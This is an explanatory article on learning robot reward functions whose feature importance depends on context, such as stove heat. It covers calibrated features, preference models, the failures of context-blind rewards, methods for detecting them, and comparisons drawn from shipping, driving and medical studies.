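# Learning robot reward functions when the meaning of a feature depends on context

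## Features, rewards and context in robot learning

In robot learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot can be in, with higher numbers for situations people prefer. The robot plans its movements to maximize the total. Engineers can write the function by hand, but people care about several things at once and find it hard to put exact figures on them, so many researchers try to learn it from people instead, by watching them do the task or asking them questions. This is harder when what people want depends on the surroundings. For example, a robot arm may pass directly over a stove that is off, but should keep well away from it when it is on high. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) proposes calibrated features for this problem, which are learned functions that adjust each quantity the robot measures according to the surroundings.

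In their kitchen example, a robot arm works at a counter near a stove, a laptop and a person, sometimes carrying a utensil and sometimes a cup. The distance from the robot's hand to the stove matters more when the stove is hotter. Similarly, the distance to the person matters more when the utensil is sharper, and the distance to the laptop matters more when the cup is fuller.

The robot's *state* is the list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. In the simulations of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues the list has 23 entries: three for the position of the hand, nine for its orientation, nine for the positions of the laptop, the stove and the person, and two for conditions such as stove heat and cup fullness. A *base feature* is a number computed from the state that measures one aspect of the behaviour, before context comes into it. Their stove distance, for example,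 is the horizontal distance between hand and stove, cut off at a maximum and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (Height doesn't enter into it, so a hand high above the burner scores the same as a hand touching it.)

The simplest reward built on such features is linear. Each feature gets a fixed number, its *reward weight*, and the reward of a state s is the weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s)

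where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the features and w₁, w₂ and w₃ the weights. Here is a small invented case with two states. In A the hand is nearly over the stove and far from the person; in B it has swung away from the stove and towards the person.

| Feature | Weight | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stove distance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Person distance | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Laptop distance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
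| Reward | | 1.28 | 1.34 |

B scores slightly higher. The weights make a given gain in distance from the person worth twice the same gain in distance from the laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) scores a whole movement by adding up the rewards of the states along it, as is usual with linear rewards.

Many current robots have no such formula. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from structured pipelines to end-to-end systems, which learn to map camera images and other sensor readings directly to actions. A reward over named features is towards the structured end, and is attractive because a person can read it and dispute individual terms.

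### Learning the weights from people

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from demonstrations. A person steers a robot arm through the task a few times, and the learner looks for a reward under which that behaviour would have been the best available. If the reward is linear, the learner adds up each feature along the demonstrations and searches for weights whose best behaviour produces the same totals on average. Many rewards can meet this condition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Learners therefore need some further assumption, and a common one is that people demonstrate imperfectly but are more likely to produce movements with higher reward. Even then, demonstrations give more information about some features than others. Merker and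 colleagues give the example of someone who carefully steers a knife around a hot stovetop and an overhead rack but doesn't consistently keep it away from every person in the room.

Comparisons ask less of the person. In a *reward query* the robot shows two states and asks which one the person prefers overall. To turn answers into weights, the learner needs a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

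P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = exp(R(s₁)) / [exp(R(s₁)) + exp(R(s₂))]

Dividing through shows that the probability depends only on the difference R(s₁) − R(s₂). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the difference grows. For states A and B above, the difference is 0.06, so the model gives B a 51.5% chance. Some versions multiply the rewards by a constant that sets how reliably people choose the state with the higher reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use 20 for their simulated people, which would raise B's chance to about 77%. Training adjusts the weights to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. The method also works when the reward is not linear. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents the same formula as a way to get a reward when designing one from camera images would be too hard.

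The Bradley–Terry formula scores each option without looking at the other, which can make its rankings less accurate. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a general-purpose model for judging videos of robots, compared Bradley–Terry training with a network that sees both videos at once and directly predicts which is better. On unfamiliar test data, the paper's measure of how well the model ranks attempts rose from 0.325 with Bradley–Terry to 0.655 with direct prediction. Bradley–Terry may therefore be the weaker choice for large video models. But a robot planning a movement needs to score a single state without comparing it to another, and a Bradley–Terry reward can do this.

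### Context elements and saliency

Nothing in the table above depends on whether the stove is on. B's narrow win looks reasonable if the stove is on high. If the stove is off, the distance to it should not count, and A should win by 0.5, its whole advantage on distance from the person. With these fixed weights, a robot would still choose B and move closer to the person to avoid a cold stove.

A *context element* is a part of the state that changes how much a feature matters, such as stove heat, utensil sharpness or cup fullness. The *saliency* of a feature is how much differences in that feature matter in a given context. When the stove is off, distance from the stove has no saliency, because being two steps away is as good as being ten steps away. The saliency rises as the stove heats up, even if the distance stays the same.

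The surroundings can also change a feature's value without changing its meaning, and the two effects are easy to confuse. In *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing informative comparison questions, the same path can cross different types of terrain in different environments. The path's features then change with the environment, but the method still estimates a single set of weights. Moving the stove half a metre to the left also changes feature values, and an ordinary linear reward can handle that. Turning the stove on is a different kind of change, because every base feature keeps its value.

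Machine learning had a formal account of this distinction well before the robot papers. Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* divides the features used to classify examples into three types. A *primary* feature helps to predict the class even on its own, a *contextual* feature helps only in combination with others, and an *irrelevant* feature never helps. In recognising spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant. The formal definition uses the smallest number of other features one must know before a feature affects the class probabilities. This number is zero for a primary feature and at least one for a contextual feature, and it does not exist for an irrelevant feature.

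Turney illustrates this with invented probabilities for three yes-or-no features, which carry over to the kitchen with new labels. Let the class be whether a person finds a state acceptable, let the primary feature be whether the hand is near the stove, and let the contextual one be whether the stove is on. Turney's numbers then give these chances that the state is acceptable:

| | Hand near stove | Hand far from stove | Distance unknown |
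| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stove on | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Stove off | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Heat unknown | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column shows that heat is contextual, because knowing only that the stove is on does not help predict whether the state is acceptable. The bottom row shows that distance is primary, though only weakly. Comparing the stove-on and stove-off rows shows that distance is more salient when the stove is on. It shifts the chance by 40 percentage points with the stove on and by about 7 with it off. In Turney's terms, stove distance is *context-sensitive* to stove heat.

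Turney's strict definition fits a real kitchen somewhat loosely. A hot stove probably makes more positions objectionable. If so, heat alone does predict something and would count as primary under that definition. The definition fits better when a person compares two states with the same stove heat, because heat alone then favours neither state and matters only in combination with the distances.

Turney wanted programs to find contextual features without a user pointing them out, but acknowledged that the paper offered no theorems or experiments. He also noted that random noise in a finite sample will make nearly every feature look primary, so the program needs a threshold, and that checking every combination of features soon becomes impossible. The problem is somewhat easier for robots because the designer has already named the base features, leaving only the context elements to find. Forsey-Smerek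 and colleagues don't tell their learner which of the 23 numbers in the state are context, so it has to infer this from people's answers.

### Three meanings of "context"

Papers on preferences use the word "context" for at least three things. In the kitchen, it means surrounding conditions, such as heat, sharpness and fullness, which can change gradually and in the middle of a task.

In other work, "context" means which task the robot is doing, or for whom. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues discuss earlier systems whose reward depends on both features and context, where the context is given as a ready-made label or description of the task. Under this approach, "kitchen with a hot stove" and "kitchen with a cold stove" can become two tasks with two rewards, and the robot may have to learn the second from scratch. The user's identity can serve as context in a similar way. *Capturing Individual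 Human Preferences with Reward Features* models each user's preferences as a different weighted combination of features that all users share. This is close to the reverse of the kitchen case, because the weights vary from person to person while the features stay the same.

Psychologists who study choice often use "context" to mean the set of options on offer. In *Contextual Sensitivity in Naturalistic Multi-alternative Choice*, Trueblood, Holmes and Hayes refer to decades of research on such "context effects". In one of them, the attraction effect, people choosing between two apartments pick the first more often when a third is added that is plainly worse than the first. A Bradley–Terry reward can't represent this, because it scores each option separately. The problem is less pressing for robots that learn from pairs of states, because those queries include no third option.

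### The fixed-preference hypothesis

Calibrated features rest on a hypothesis about how context affects people's preferences. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that a change in context often changes the saliency of particular features while the general preference, such as safety over speed, stays the same. Someone who lets the robot reach across a cold stove but not a hot one values safety equally in both cases. They also argue that the effect of context doesn't depend on the preference. For example, a cold stove makes stove distance irrelevant to cautious and hurried people alike. If this second claim holds, a robot can learn once how heat affects the saliency of stove distance and reuse the result for people and tasks with quite different weights.

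Forsey-Smerek and colleagues draw on cognitive science for the idea that a feature's importance shifts with context. They cite *The hierarchical construction of value* (2021), in which O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya argue that the brain constructs an option's value at the moment of decision rather than looking up a stored one. In their account, the brain weights and combines features at several levels of abstraction, partly in the prefrontal cortex. This suits a reward built in layers, with raw measurements at the bottom and general concerns such as safety higher up. It is weaker support for the claim that the top layer stays fixed, since a brain that combines features by weight could also change the weights.

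A later brain-imaging preprint, *The neural computations underlying context dependent attribute-based valuation of complex stimuli*, bears more directly on the layers. The researchers asked 95 people online and 35 in a scanner to rate 75 items of clothing under three different goals. How much each attribute contributed to the ratings varied markedly with the goal. In the scanner data, visual areas represented the plain level of an attribute, while regions of the prefrontal cortex represented what the attribute was worth under the current goal, along with the overall value of the item. Calibrated features follow the same order, in which a feature is measured, adjusted for context and then combined with the others. But the experiment varied context in the sense of task identity, by changing people's goals, so the result provides little evidence about whether a person's goals stay fixed when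 only the stove heats up.

Overall choices also can't show whether context changed a feature's saliency or its weight, at least within one task. Suppose that differences in stove distance count half as much when the stove is lukewarm as when it is hot. The saliency may have halved while the weight stayed at 0.8, or the weight may have dropped to 0.4. Both descriptions give every state the same reward, so no reward query can distinguish them. The hypothesis can be tested when the general preference changes, for instance when the robot moves to a household that puts speed well ahead of safety. If the learned effect of heat carries over and only the weights need relearning, separating saliency from weight was useful. The separation would fail for people whose trade-offs also change with the surroundings, such as a cook who normally protects the laptop above all else but stops caring about it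 once a pan catches fire.

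## What a reward that ignores context gets wrong, and how to detect it

With fixed weights, the robot in the earlier example moved closer to a person to avoid a cold stove. Changing the weights cannot always fix such errors, because for some pairs of options, no single set of weights gives the right choice both when the stove is off and when it is on. The problem is the *context-blind reward*, which combines base features in the same way in every context.

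### One pair of paths, two right answers

Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup across the counter by either of two paths. To keep the arithmetic short, we score each path at a single state. Path A passes fairly near the stove (distance 0.5) and well clear of the laptop (0.9). Path B stays far from the stove (0.9) but comes close to the laptop (0.3).

The person's true weights are 1 for the stove and 0.5 for the laptop. The reward uses laptop distance as measured, but replaces stove distance with the output of a function of distance and heat that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote for their simulated people. With the stove off, the function returns 1 at any distance. At full heat, it returns 0 for path A and 0.61 for path B.

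| | Stove term | Laptop term | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stove off, path A | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Stove off, path B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Full heat, path A | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Full heat, path B | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

So A is better by 0.30 when the stove is off, and B is better by 0.31 at full heat. (The switch comes early, at about 15% of full heat.)

Now take a context-blind linear reward with any stove weight w₁ and laptop weight w₂. It prefers A when

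0.5w₁ + 0.9w₂ > 0.9w₁ + 0.3w₂

which simplifies to w₂ > ⅔w₁. Heat appears nowhere in this condition. If the laptop weight is more than two thirds of the stove weight, the robot always takes A and is wrong when the stove is hot. If it is less, the robot always takes B and is wrong when the stove is off. At exactly two thirds the paths tie, and the robot has no basis for choosing in either context.

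Knowing the person's true trade-off doesn't help. The true laptop weight is half the stove weight, so a designer who applied these weights to the raw distances would get a robot that always takes B. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network that takes only the two distances as input wouldn't help either, because the network would still give each path the same score in both contexts.

### Adding heat as a separate term

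The obvious repair is to give heat its own weight:

R = w₁ × stove distance + w₂ × laptop distance + w₃ × heat

Adding w₃ × heat to the reward doesn't change the choice between A and B. The stove is equally hot whichever path the robot takes, so the term adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry probability therefore doesn't change either. The same is true of heat squared or any other function of the context alone.

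The mistake is easy to miss because the extra term can improve test results. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues draw pairs of states at random, so the two states in a pair usually have different stove heats. Suppose one pair compares path A, past a cold stove, with path B, past a hot one. The true rewards are 1.45 for A and 0.76 for B. The true weights on raw distances give 0.95 and 1.05, which is the wrong order. Adding a heat weight of −0.5 lowers B's reward to 0.55 and corrects the order. Reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order, can therefore rise while the robot keeps taking the same paths. A designer should also measure accuracy on pairs that share a context, since the robot chooses between such pairs when it plans.

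Multiplying heat by stove distance works, at least in this example. Suppose heat runs from 0 to 1 and the reward is heat × stove distance plus half the laptop distance. With the stove off, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.15. At full heat, B scores 1.05 and A scores 0.95. Context has to change how much a difference in distance changes the reward, which a separate term can't do.

The cancellation has two exceptions. The first is when the robot can change the context itself, for instance by turning the stove off. Its options then differ in heat, so a heat term affects the choice. The second is when the options take different amounts of time. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewards learned from Arctic shipping, proves a cancellation result for whole voyages. A ship's size and type stay fixed during a voyage, so in a linear reward they add the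 same constant at every step, and over a fixed number of steps that constant cancels. The proof also extends this result to voyages that end on arrival, which looks wrong. A ship that arrives early stops collecting the constant, so the constant favours longer routes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. The study also found that removing the fixed ship attributes made the linear model's predictions worse, which suggests that they had not cancelled. In a kitchen, a per-step heat term could similarly make the robot hurry or dawdle near a hot stove without teaching it to keep its distance.

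### What the error costs

The loss from using a context-blind reward depends on how often each context occurs. If the stove is at full heat in a share p of decisions and off in the rest, a robot that always takes A loses 0.31p per decision on average, and one that always takes B loses 0.30(1 − p).

| Share of decisions with a hot stove | Average loss, always A | Average loss, always B |
| --- | --- | --- |
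| 5% | 0.016 | 0.285 |
| 25% | 0.078 | 0.225 |
| 49% | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| 75% | 0.233 | 0.075 |
| 95% | 0.295 | 0.015 |

A is the better fixed choice when the burner is hot in less than about 49% of decisions, and B is better above that. The small average losses near the ends of the table can be misleading. In the first row, always taking A is right 95% of the time and loses almost nothing on average, but it is wrong every time the burner is hot, which is when the robot needs to be careful.

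A robot that always takes B has the opposite problem: it makes needless detours. If it were trained in a busy restaurant kitchen and then moved to a home, it would keep going around the stove even when the stove was cold. The detour also puts the laptop at risk by taking the cup close to it. Needless detours may also lead to the first failure, because a user who keeps correcting them pushes the weights towards A. If the reward ignores context, the robot then takes A past the hot stove as well.

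Learning from comparisons tends to favour carelessness when the dangerous context is rare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward. For a context-blind reward, stove heat is hidden context even if the robot has a thermometer. They prove that a sufficiently flexible reward trained with the Bradley–Terry model on plenty of data ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. With only two options, this is a majority vote, so the ranking reflects how often people prefer an option but largely not how strongly they prefer it.

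Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the few who need the money.

In the kitchen example, suppose that taking A past a hot stove were ten times as bad, with a loss of 3.1. To minimize average loss, the robot should switch to B once the stove is hot in more than about 9% of decisions. A robot trained on comparisons from people who answer consistently would keep choosing A until the stove was hot in about half of decisions. Less consistent answers would bring the switch closer to the 9% threshold. If they followed the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the robot would switch at about 14%, because people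 make fewer errors when more is at stake, so their error rate reflects the stakes to some extent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares, instead of comparisons, recovers the average value of each option. That would give the rare danger its proper weight, but the robot would still take the same path in both contexts.

### Asking the same question in two contexts

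The most direct test for a context effect is to ask the same reward query twice and change only the context. For example, a person says which of two states, A or B, they prefer with the stove off, then compares the same two states with the stove on high. If the preference reverses, no reward that ignores context can reproduce both answers.

The pair has to involve a trade-off. If B were better on both stove and laptop distance, most people would choose it in either context, and the lack of a reversal would show nothing about whether context matters. Good candidates are pairs that the current reward scores almost equally but that differ clearly in the suspect feature.

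An even simpler test may be to show a person two states that differ only in distance from the stove. If the person sees no reason to avoid the stove when it's off, they should rate the two states as equal. When it's hot, they should prefer the state farther from it. A linear reward that ignores context can't match both answers, because it gives stove distance the same weight in both contexts. A zero weight produces a tie in both, and any other weight produces a preference in both.

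How many times to repeat the question depends on how reliably people answer. The simulated people in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' experiments would pick the better path about 99.8% of the time in either context, so a single reversal would be close to conclusive. People who followed the plain Bradley–Terry formula would pick A 57% of the time with the stove off and 42% with it hot. Detecting that difference reliably would take around 170 answers in each context, far too many for one pair of states. Real people are presumably somewhere in between.

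The main drawback is that the designer must already suspect that stove heat matters. In a kitchen with dozens of recorded variables, testing each one against each feature would be slow.

### Feedback that no weights explain

A designer who doesn't already suspect a particular problem can look for feedback that doesn't fit the reward under any weights. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for robot arms in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, several years before the work on calibrated features. Learners at the time usually found the weights that best explained a person's input. Bobu and colleagues also wanted the robot to notice when even those weights explained it badly.

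Their model of a person's input is

P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the movement under θ)

where θ is the set of weights and cost is reward with the sign reversed. The number β measures how closely the person's movements follow the weights. At β = 0 the movements are random with respect to θ, and at high β they are nearly optimal. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights, and call it *situational confidence*. (They keep the overall size of θ fixed, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same probabilities.) If the most likely β is below a threshold for every possible θ, the robot raises a flag. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on.

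In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf down to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot spread probability over all the weights at the lowest confidence.

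The method failed when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. From a different starting position, some people who were trying to keep the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The method also had trouble when a feature was in its model but hard to demonstrate. The optimal way to keep the cup close to the table was to lower it to table height immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration seemed to fit poorly, though all 12 together indicated the right feature.

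In a further study, another 12 people pushed the arm to correct its path while it moved, and the robot used its confidence to decide how much to learn from each push. It compared each push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and learned less from pushes that seemed inefficient by this measure. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, its path ended up significantly closer to the desired one than with a fixed β, and the two methods did equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but their ratings of whether the robot had understood them or completed the task did not differ significantly between the methods. This makes sense, since a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

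A missing context variable is harder to catch this way than a missing feature, because each answer about A and B fits some set of weights. Choosing A when the stove is cold suggests a high laptop weight, and choosing B when it is hot suggests a low one. A teaching session in a single context would therefore leave the robot fully confident. The conflict appears only after the designer pools answers from both contexts. If half of the pooled answers favour each path, a context-blind reward can do no better than give each path a 50% chance, and the robot's confidence falls sharply.

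If the stove is hot in only 5% of the answers, though, the robot can fit the data well by giving A a 95% chance and treating the other answers as mistakes, so its confidence stays fairly high. The check is therefore weakest for rare dangerous contexts. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a robot can mistake a gap in its model for slight noise in a person's input.

One remedy is to sort the answers that the reward explains badly by everything else the robot recorded at the time. If nearly all of the apparent mistakes happened next to a hot burner, they were probably not mistakes, and the designer can test whether the burner's heat is a context element. Sorting also helps separate context effects from poor teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for poorly taught features by how widely they vary across demonstrations, but someone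 who avoids the stove only when it is hot would produce the same wide variation in stove distance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a version for comparison data that learns a spread of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the inputs is affecting people's answers. On chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them, the method picked out the responses on which the two standards conflicted. In the kitchen, path A should get a wide spread if the model's inputs leave out the stove's heat. But the spread would also widen if people simply disagreed about laptops.

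### Trying the observed variables before adding a hidden one

A designer who finds a misfit can respond in two ways. One is to let the reward depend more flexibly on variables the robot already records, such as stove heat. The other is to add a hidden, or *latent*, context variable, which the learner infers from each person's or machine's past behaviour. A latent variable is attractive when behaviour differs a lot between individuals. But latent-context models usually have nonlinear rewards, and researchers often compare them with models whose rewards are linear, so it is easy to credit the latent variable with gains that come from the extra flexibility alone.

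Vaidheeswaran and colleagues separated the two. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers through the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024, and divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide. They trained three models to predict which neighbouring cell a ship enters next. All three use the same 20 variables, which cover sea ice and weather, the ship's position and destination, and its fixed attributes. The first model learns one linear reward for all ships, and the second learns one nonlinear reward for all ships. The third has the same nonlinear design and training budget as the second, but adds eight hidden numbers per ship, inferred from three of its other voyages.

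On 41 ships that the models had not seen in training, the nonlinear reward improved the likelihood of the ships' actual moves over the linear one by 50.9% with every ship weighted equally, or 30.3% with every decision weighted equally. Much of the gain came from avoiding extreme failures. For the ship that the linear model predicted worst, the typical probability assigned to its actual next move rose from 0.6% to 22%. Adding the hidden context then reduced the likelihood by 16.5%. The comparison between linear and nonlinear rewards is less controlled than the one with and without context, because the linear and nonlinear models also used different training methods, so some of the 50.9% may not be due to nonlinearity.

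A ship's identity accounted for 33% of the variation in measures such as speed and straightness of route, but most of this came from where the ships were going. Only speed varied strongly between ships, and that variation mostly disappeared after the researchers subtracted the average speed on each route. Sea ice is a plausible reason, since ships cross the same corridor quickly in open water and slowly in heavy ice. The models also didn't predict speed, so hidden information about it had little chance to help.

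Varying the hidden numbers changed the reward 60% as much as varying the ship's situation and move did. They mostly re-encoded ship attributes already in the model's inputs, and a linear formula could recover 63% of the variation in those attributes from the hidden numbers. The researchers had predicted that hidden context might become useful if they removed the attributes from the inputs, but when they did, the model without hidden context still did better.

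Arctic ships may still have hidden preferences that the latent-context model missed. In a separate check, the researchers generated artificial voyages with two hidden styles, each favouring different compass directions. A model told each ship's style could have predicted moves noticeably better. The latent-context model still did worse than the plain nonlinear one, and its hidden numbers identified the styles no better than chance. The check was small, with one training run and ten test ships, but it suggests that this method can miss hidden context, which weakens the negative result on the real voyages.

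The designer of a kitchen robot should start with the variables the robot already records, such as stove heat and cup fullness. The designer can group the answers by person or household, measure how much the groups disagree, and then measure again using only answers given at similar heat and fullness. If the disagreement mostly disappears, a shared reward that uses heat and fullness flexibly should be enough. If it persists, people may really differ, or the robot may lack a variable that matters. The flexible reward must also predict held-out answers better than a reward that ignores context, since a more flexible model nearly always fits its training data better.

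Good prediction is not enough either. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also used each reward to plan complete routes, and then to train a new agent from scratch with the reward frozen. The three models ranked differently in each test.

| | Linear | Nonlinear | Nonlinear with hidden context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical probability given to a ship's real next move | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| Length of planned route compared with the real one | 0.77 times | 12–14 times | 12–14 times |
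| Share of voyages on which a new agent reached its destination | 17.5% | 59.1% | 59.2% |

The linear reward predicted single moves worst but produced by far the most realistic routes, although in the examples shown they followed the right corridor without reaching the destination. The nonlinear rewards produced unrealistically long routes, but new agents trained on them did much better. An agent trained on the linear reward reached its destination on up to 38.5% of voyages early in training, then got worse as it learned to stay in high-reward cells. A kitchen reward that orders pairs of states correctly could fail in the same way, so a designer should also check the paths the robot plans with it, both when the stove is on and when it is off.

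## Choosing a form for a context-dependent reward

Multiplying stove distance by heat made the robot choose correctly between paths A and B, but only because the designer already knew to multiply by heat. There are at least six general ways to let context change a reward. They differ in whether the designer has to name the contexts in advance, whether the context can vary continuously (as stove heat does), and how much data learning takes. They also differ in how much of what it has learned the robot can keep when the person's priorities change, for example when it moves to a household that cares more about speed.

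In the formulas below, φ(s) is the list of base features in state s, and c is the context. The expression w · φ(s) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in w.

### A separate reward for each context

The simplest form gives each context its own weights:

R(s) = w_c · φ(s)

In the kitchen, the stove can have a weight of 0 when it is off and 1 when it is hot, while the laptop's weight stays at 0.5. These weights are enough to make the robot take A when the stove is off and B when it is hot. Each set of weights can be read on its own, and the usual methods for learning a linear reward need no change. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) report in *Driving Style Encoder* that, in their earlier work on automated driving, separate rewards for a few predefined situations did better than a single expert-tuned reward.

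The drawback is that each context's reward is learned only from that context's data. If the stove is hot in 5% of 200 answers, only ten answers are available for learning the hot-stove reward. The laptop weight must also be relearned from those ten, even though heat doesn't affect it. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, analysed the same problem in classifiers by comparing a separate classifier for each context with a method that shares whatever the contexts have in common. In the rarer context, the separate classifiers have a higher upper bound on error, by a factor that scales as 1/√p, where p is that context's share of the data. Ignoring constants, the factor is about 4.5 when the share is 5% and 10 when it is 1%.

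The number of contexts grows quickly as features are added. Dividing stove heat, utensil sharpness and cup fullness into five levels each gives 125 combinations, and the reward still jumps whenever the heat crosses from one level to the next.

Designers now have less need to name contexts by hand. Some learning algorithms group demonstrations automatically and fit one reward to each group, although Forsey-Smerek and colleagues point out that early versions didn't share information between groups. More recently, *VLM-CASE* (2026) used a model that reads camera images to name the driving conditions. A mapping then turns the name into limits on what the vehicle can do and what it can know about its surroundings. These are safety limits, not rewards, but a kitchen robot could use the same approach to choose among several rewards. It would still have to relearn all of them for a new household,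 because each reward's weights combine the person's priorities with the effect of the context.

### Weights computed from the context

Instead of storing a separate set of weights for each context, the robot can learn a function f that turns the context into weights:

R(s) = f(c) · φ(s)

Every demonstration then helps train the same function, and the robot can compute weights for contexts it has never encountered. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for contextual Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task, consisting of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the reward. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of such tasks with the same states and actions, in which the context determines the reward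 and sometimes the probabilities.

In the simplest version, f is linear. The learner keeps a table W with one row of weights for each basic context, and an intermediate context gets a weighted average of the rows. For the kitchen, the stove and laptop weights could be (0, 0.5) for a cold stove and (1, 0.5) for full heat, so at half heat the robot would use (0.5, 0.5). This reward equals heat times stove distance plus half the laptop distance. It is right for a cold stove and at full heat, but it switches from A to B only at 75% of full heat, while the simulated person's true reward switches at about 15%. Between those two heats, the robot passes too close to the stove. To switch at the right point and still end at 1, the stove weight would have to reach 0.75 by 15% heat and then climb slowly, which takes a nonlinear f such as a neural network. Even with a nonlinear f, a weight scales a feature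 equally over its whole range, so it can't make the first few centimetres from a hot burner count more than the next few.

To learn W from demonstrations, Belogolovsky and colleagues minimize

Loss(W) = average over contexts of [best total reward available under W − demonstrator's total reward under W]

When the loss is zero, the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal in every context. At each step, the algorithm takes one context, plans the best behaviour under the current table, and compares that behaviour's feature totals with the demonstrator's. It then adjusts the table to raise the reward of the demonstrator's behaviour relative to the planned one. A table of zeros would also give zero loss, so one version of the algorithm rescales the table to a fixed length after every step. With a linear f, the loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima. The algorithm needs only one demonstration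 per context.

The alternative, behavioural cloning, is to learn actions directly from the context and state without learning a reward. This can be harder when the best action changes abruptly. In the kitchen, the reward changes gradually as the stove heats up, but the best path switches from A to B at one particular temperature. In a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening infection, behavioural cloning matched the training examples almost perfectly but needed far more of them than reward learning did to do well on new patients.

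Belogolovsky and colleagues then used the records of 14,591 real patients. The context was seven facts about each patient, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. The models had to predict which of five dose levels of a blood-pressure drug the clinicians chose in each four-hour period.

| Model | Agreement with clinicians |
| --- | --- |
| Reward with nonlinear weights | 83.7% |
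| Behavioural cloning | 73.1% |
| Reward with linear weights | 45.2% |

They take the result as a sign that doctors personalize treatment. But all three models received the context, so the comparison shows that the choice of f can matter a great deal, not how much the context contributed. A context-blind reward trained with an equally large network would have been a better test, especially since the later study of Arctic ships found large gains from flexibility and none from hidden context. Agreement with clinicians also doesn't establish that a treatment is good.

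Some contexts, such as a patient's age during treatment, stay fixed, but others can change mid-task, as when a stove heats up while the robot reaches across it. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, criticizes the field for treating context as a single signal that never changes during a task. He separates contexts that the environment imposes, such as the type of ground, from those that the agent's own behaviour changes, such as battery charge. Imposed contexts tend to stay constant and then jump, while those the agent changes tend to drift. In the kitchen, a burner that someone else controls is imposed on the robot, but the robot partly determines how full a cup is if it pours or spills.

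Rosbach and colleagues had already let the weights change during a drive. Their planner generates many candidate manoeuvres in each planning cycle and scores them on 15 features, such as acceleration, distance from the lane centre and closeness to curbs. A neural network reads the features and actions of all the candidates and predicts the 15 weights for the next cycle. The car averages the last few predictions so that the weights don't change abruptly. The network infers the situation from the available manoeuvres, so nobody has to specify the context.

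The network was trained and tested on three drives through central Hamburg, without predicting how other road users would move. On sharp curves and on turns at traffic lights, its paths were on average 21% closer to the human driver's than those from rewards fitted to automatically formed groups. The network also roughly matched separate linear rewards trained with the situation labels, and on stopping and starting at lights it came 13% closer to the human. On plain lane following it did worse than both alternatives, and its weights varied a lot although they hardly needed to change.

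Constantly changing weights can also make a car start one manoeuvre and then abandon it. Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Planning on the fast lane*, addressed this by making each new reward a weighted mixture of recent ones, with a network setting the proportions. On a simulated oval with up to 15 slower vehicles, the reward stayed steady during each driving task but responded quickly when the task changed. A kitchen robot that recomputes its weights as a burner warms up may need similar smoothing, at least when the heat reading is noisy.

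A recent variant needs no demonstrations. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a language model a description of the scene and the user's request. The model sets each weight in the car's cost function to a whole number from 0 to 10 and explains the changes in plain words. A designer could try this on a kitchen robot within an afternoon, but the weights would reflect what the language model learned about stoves in general rather than a particular person's answers.

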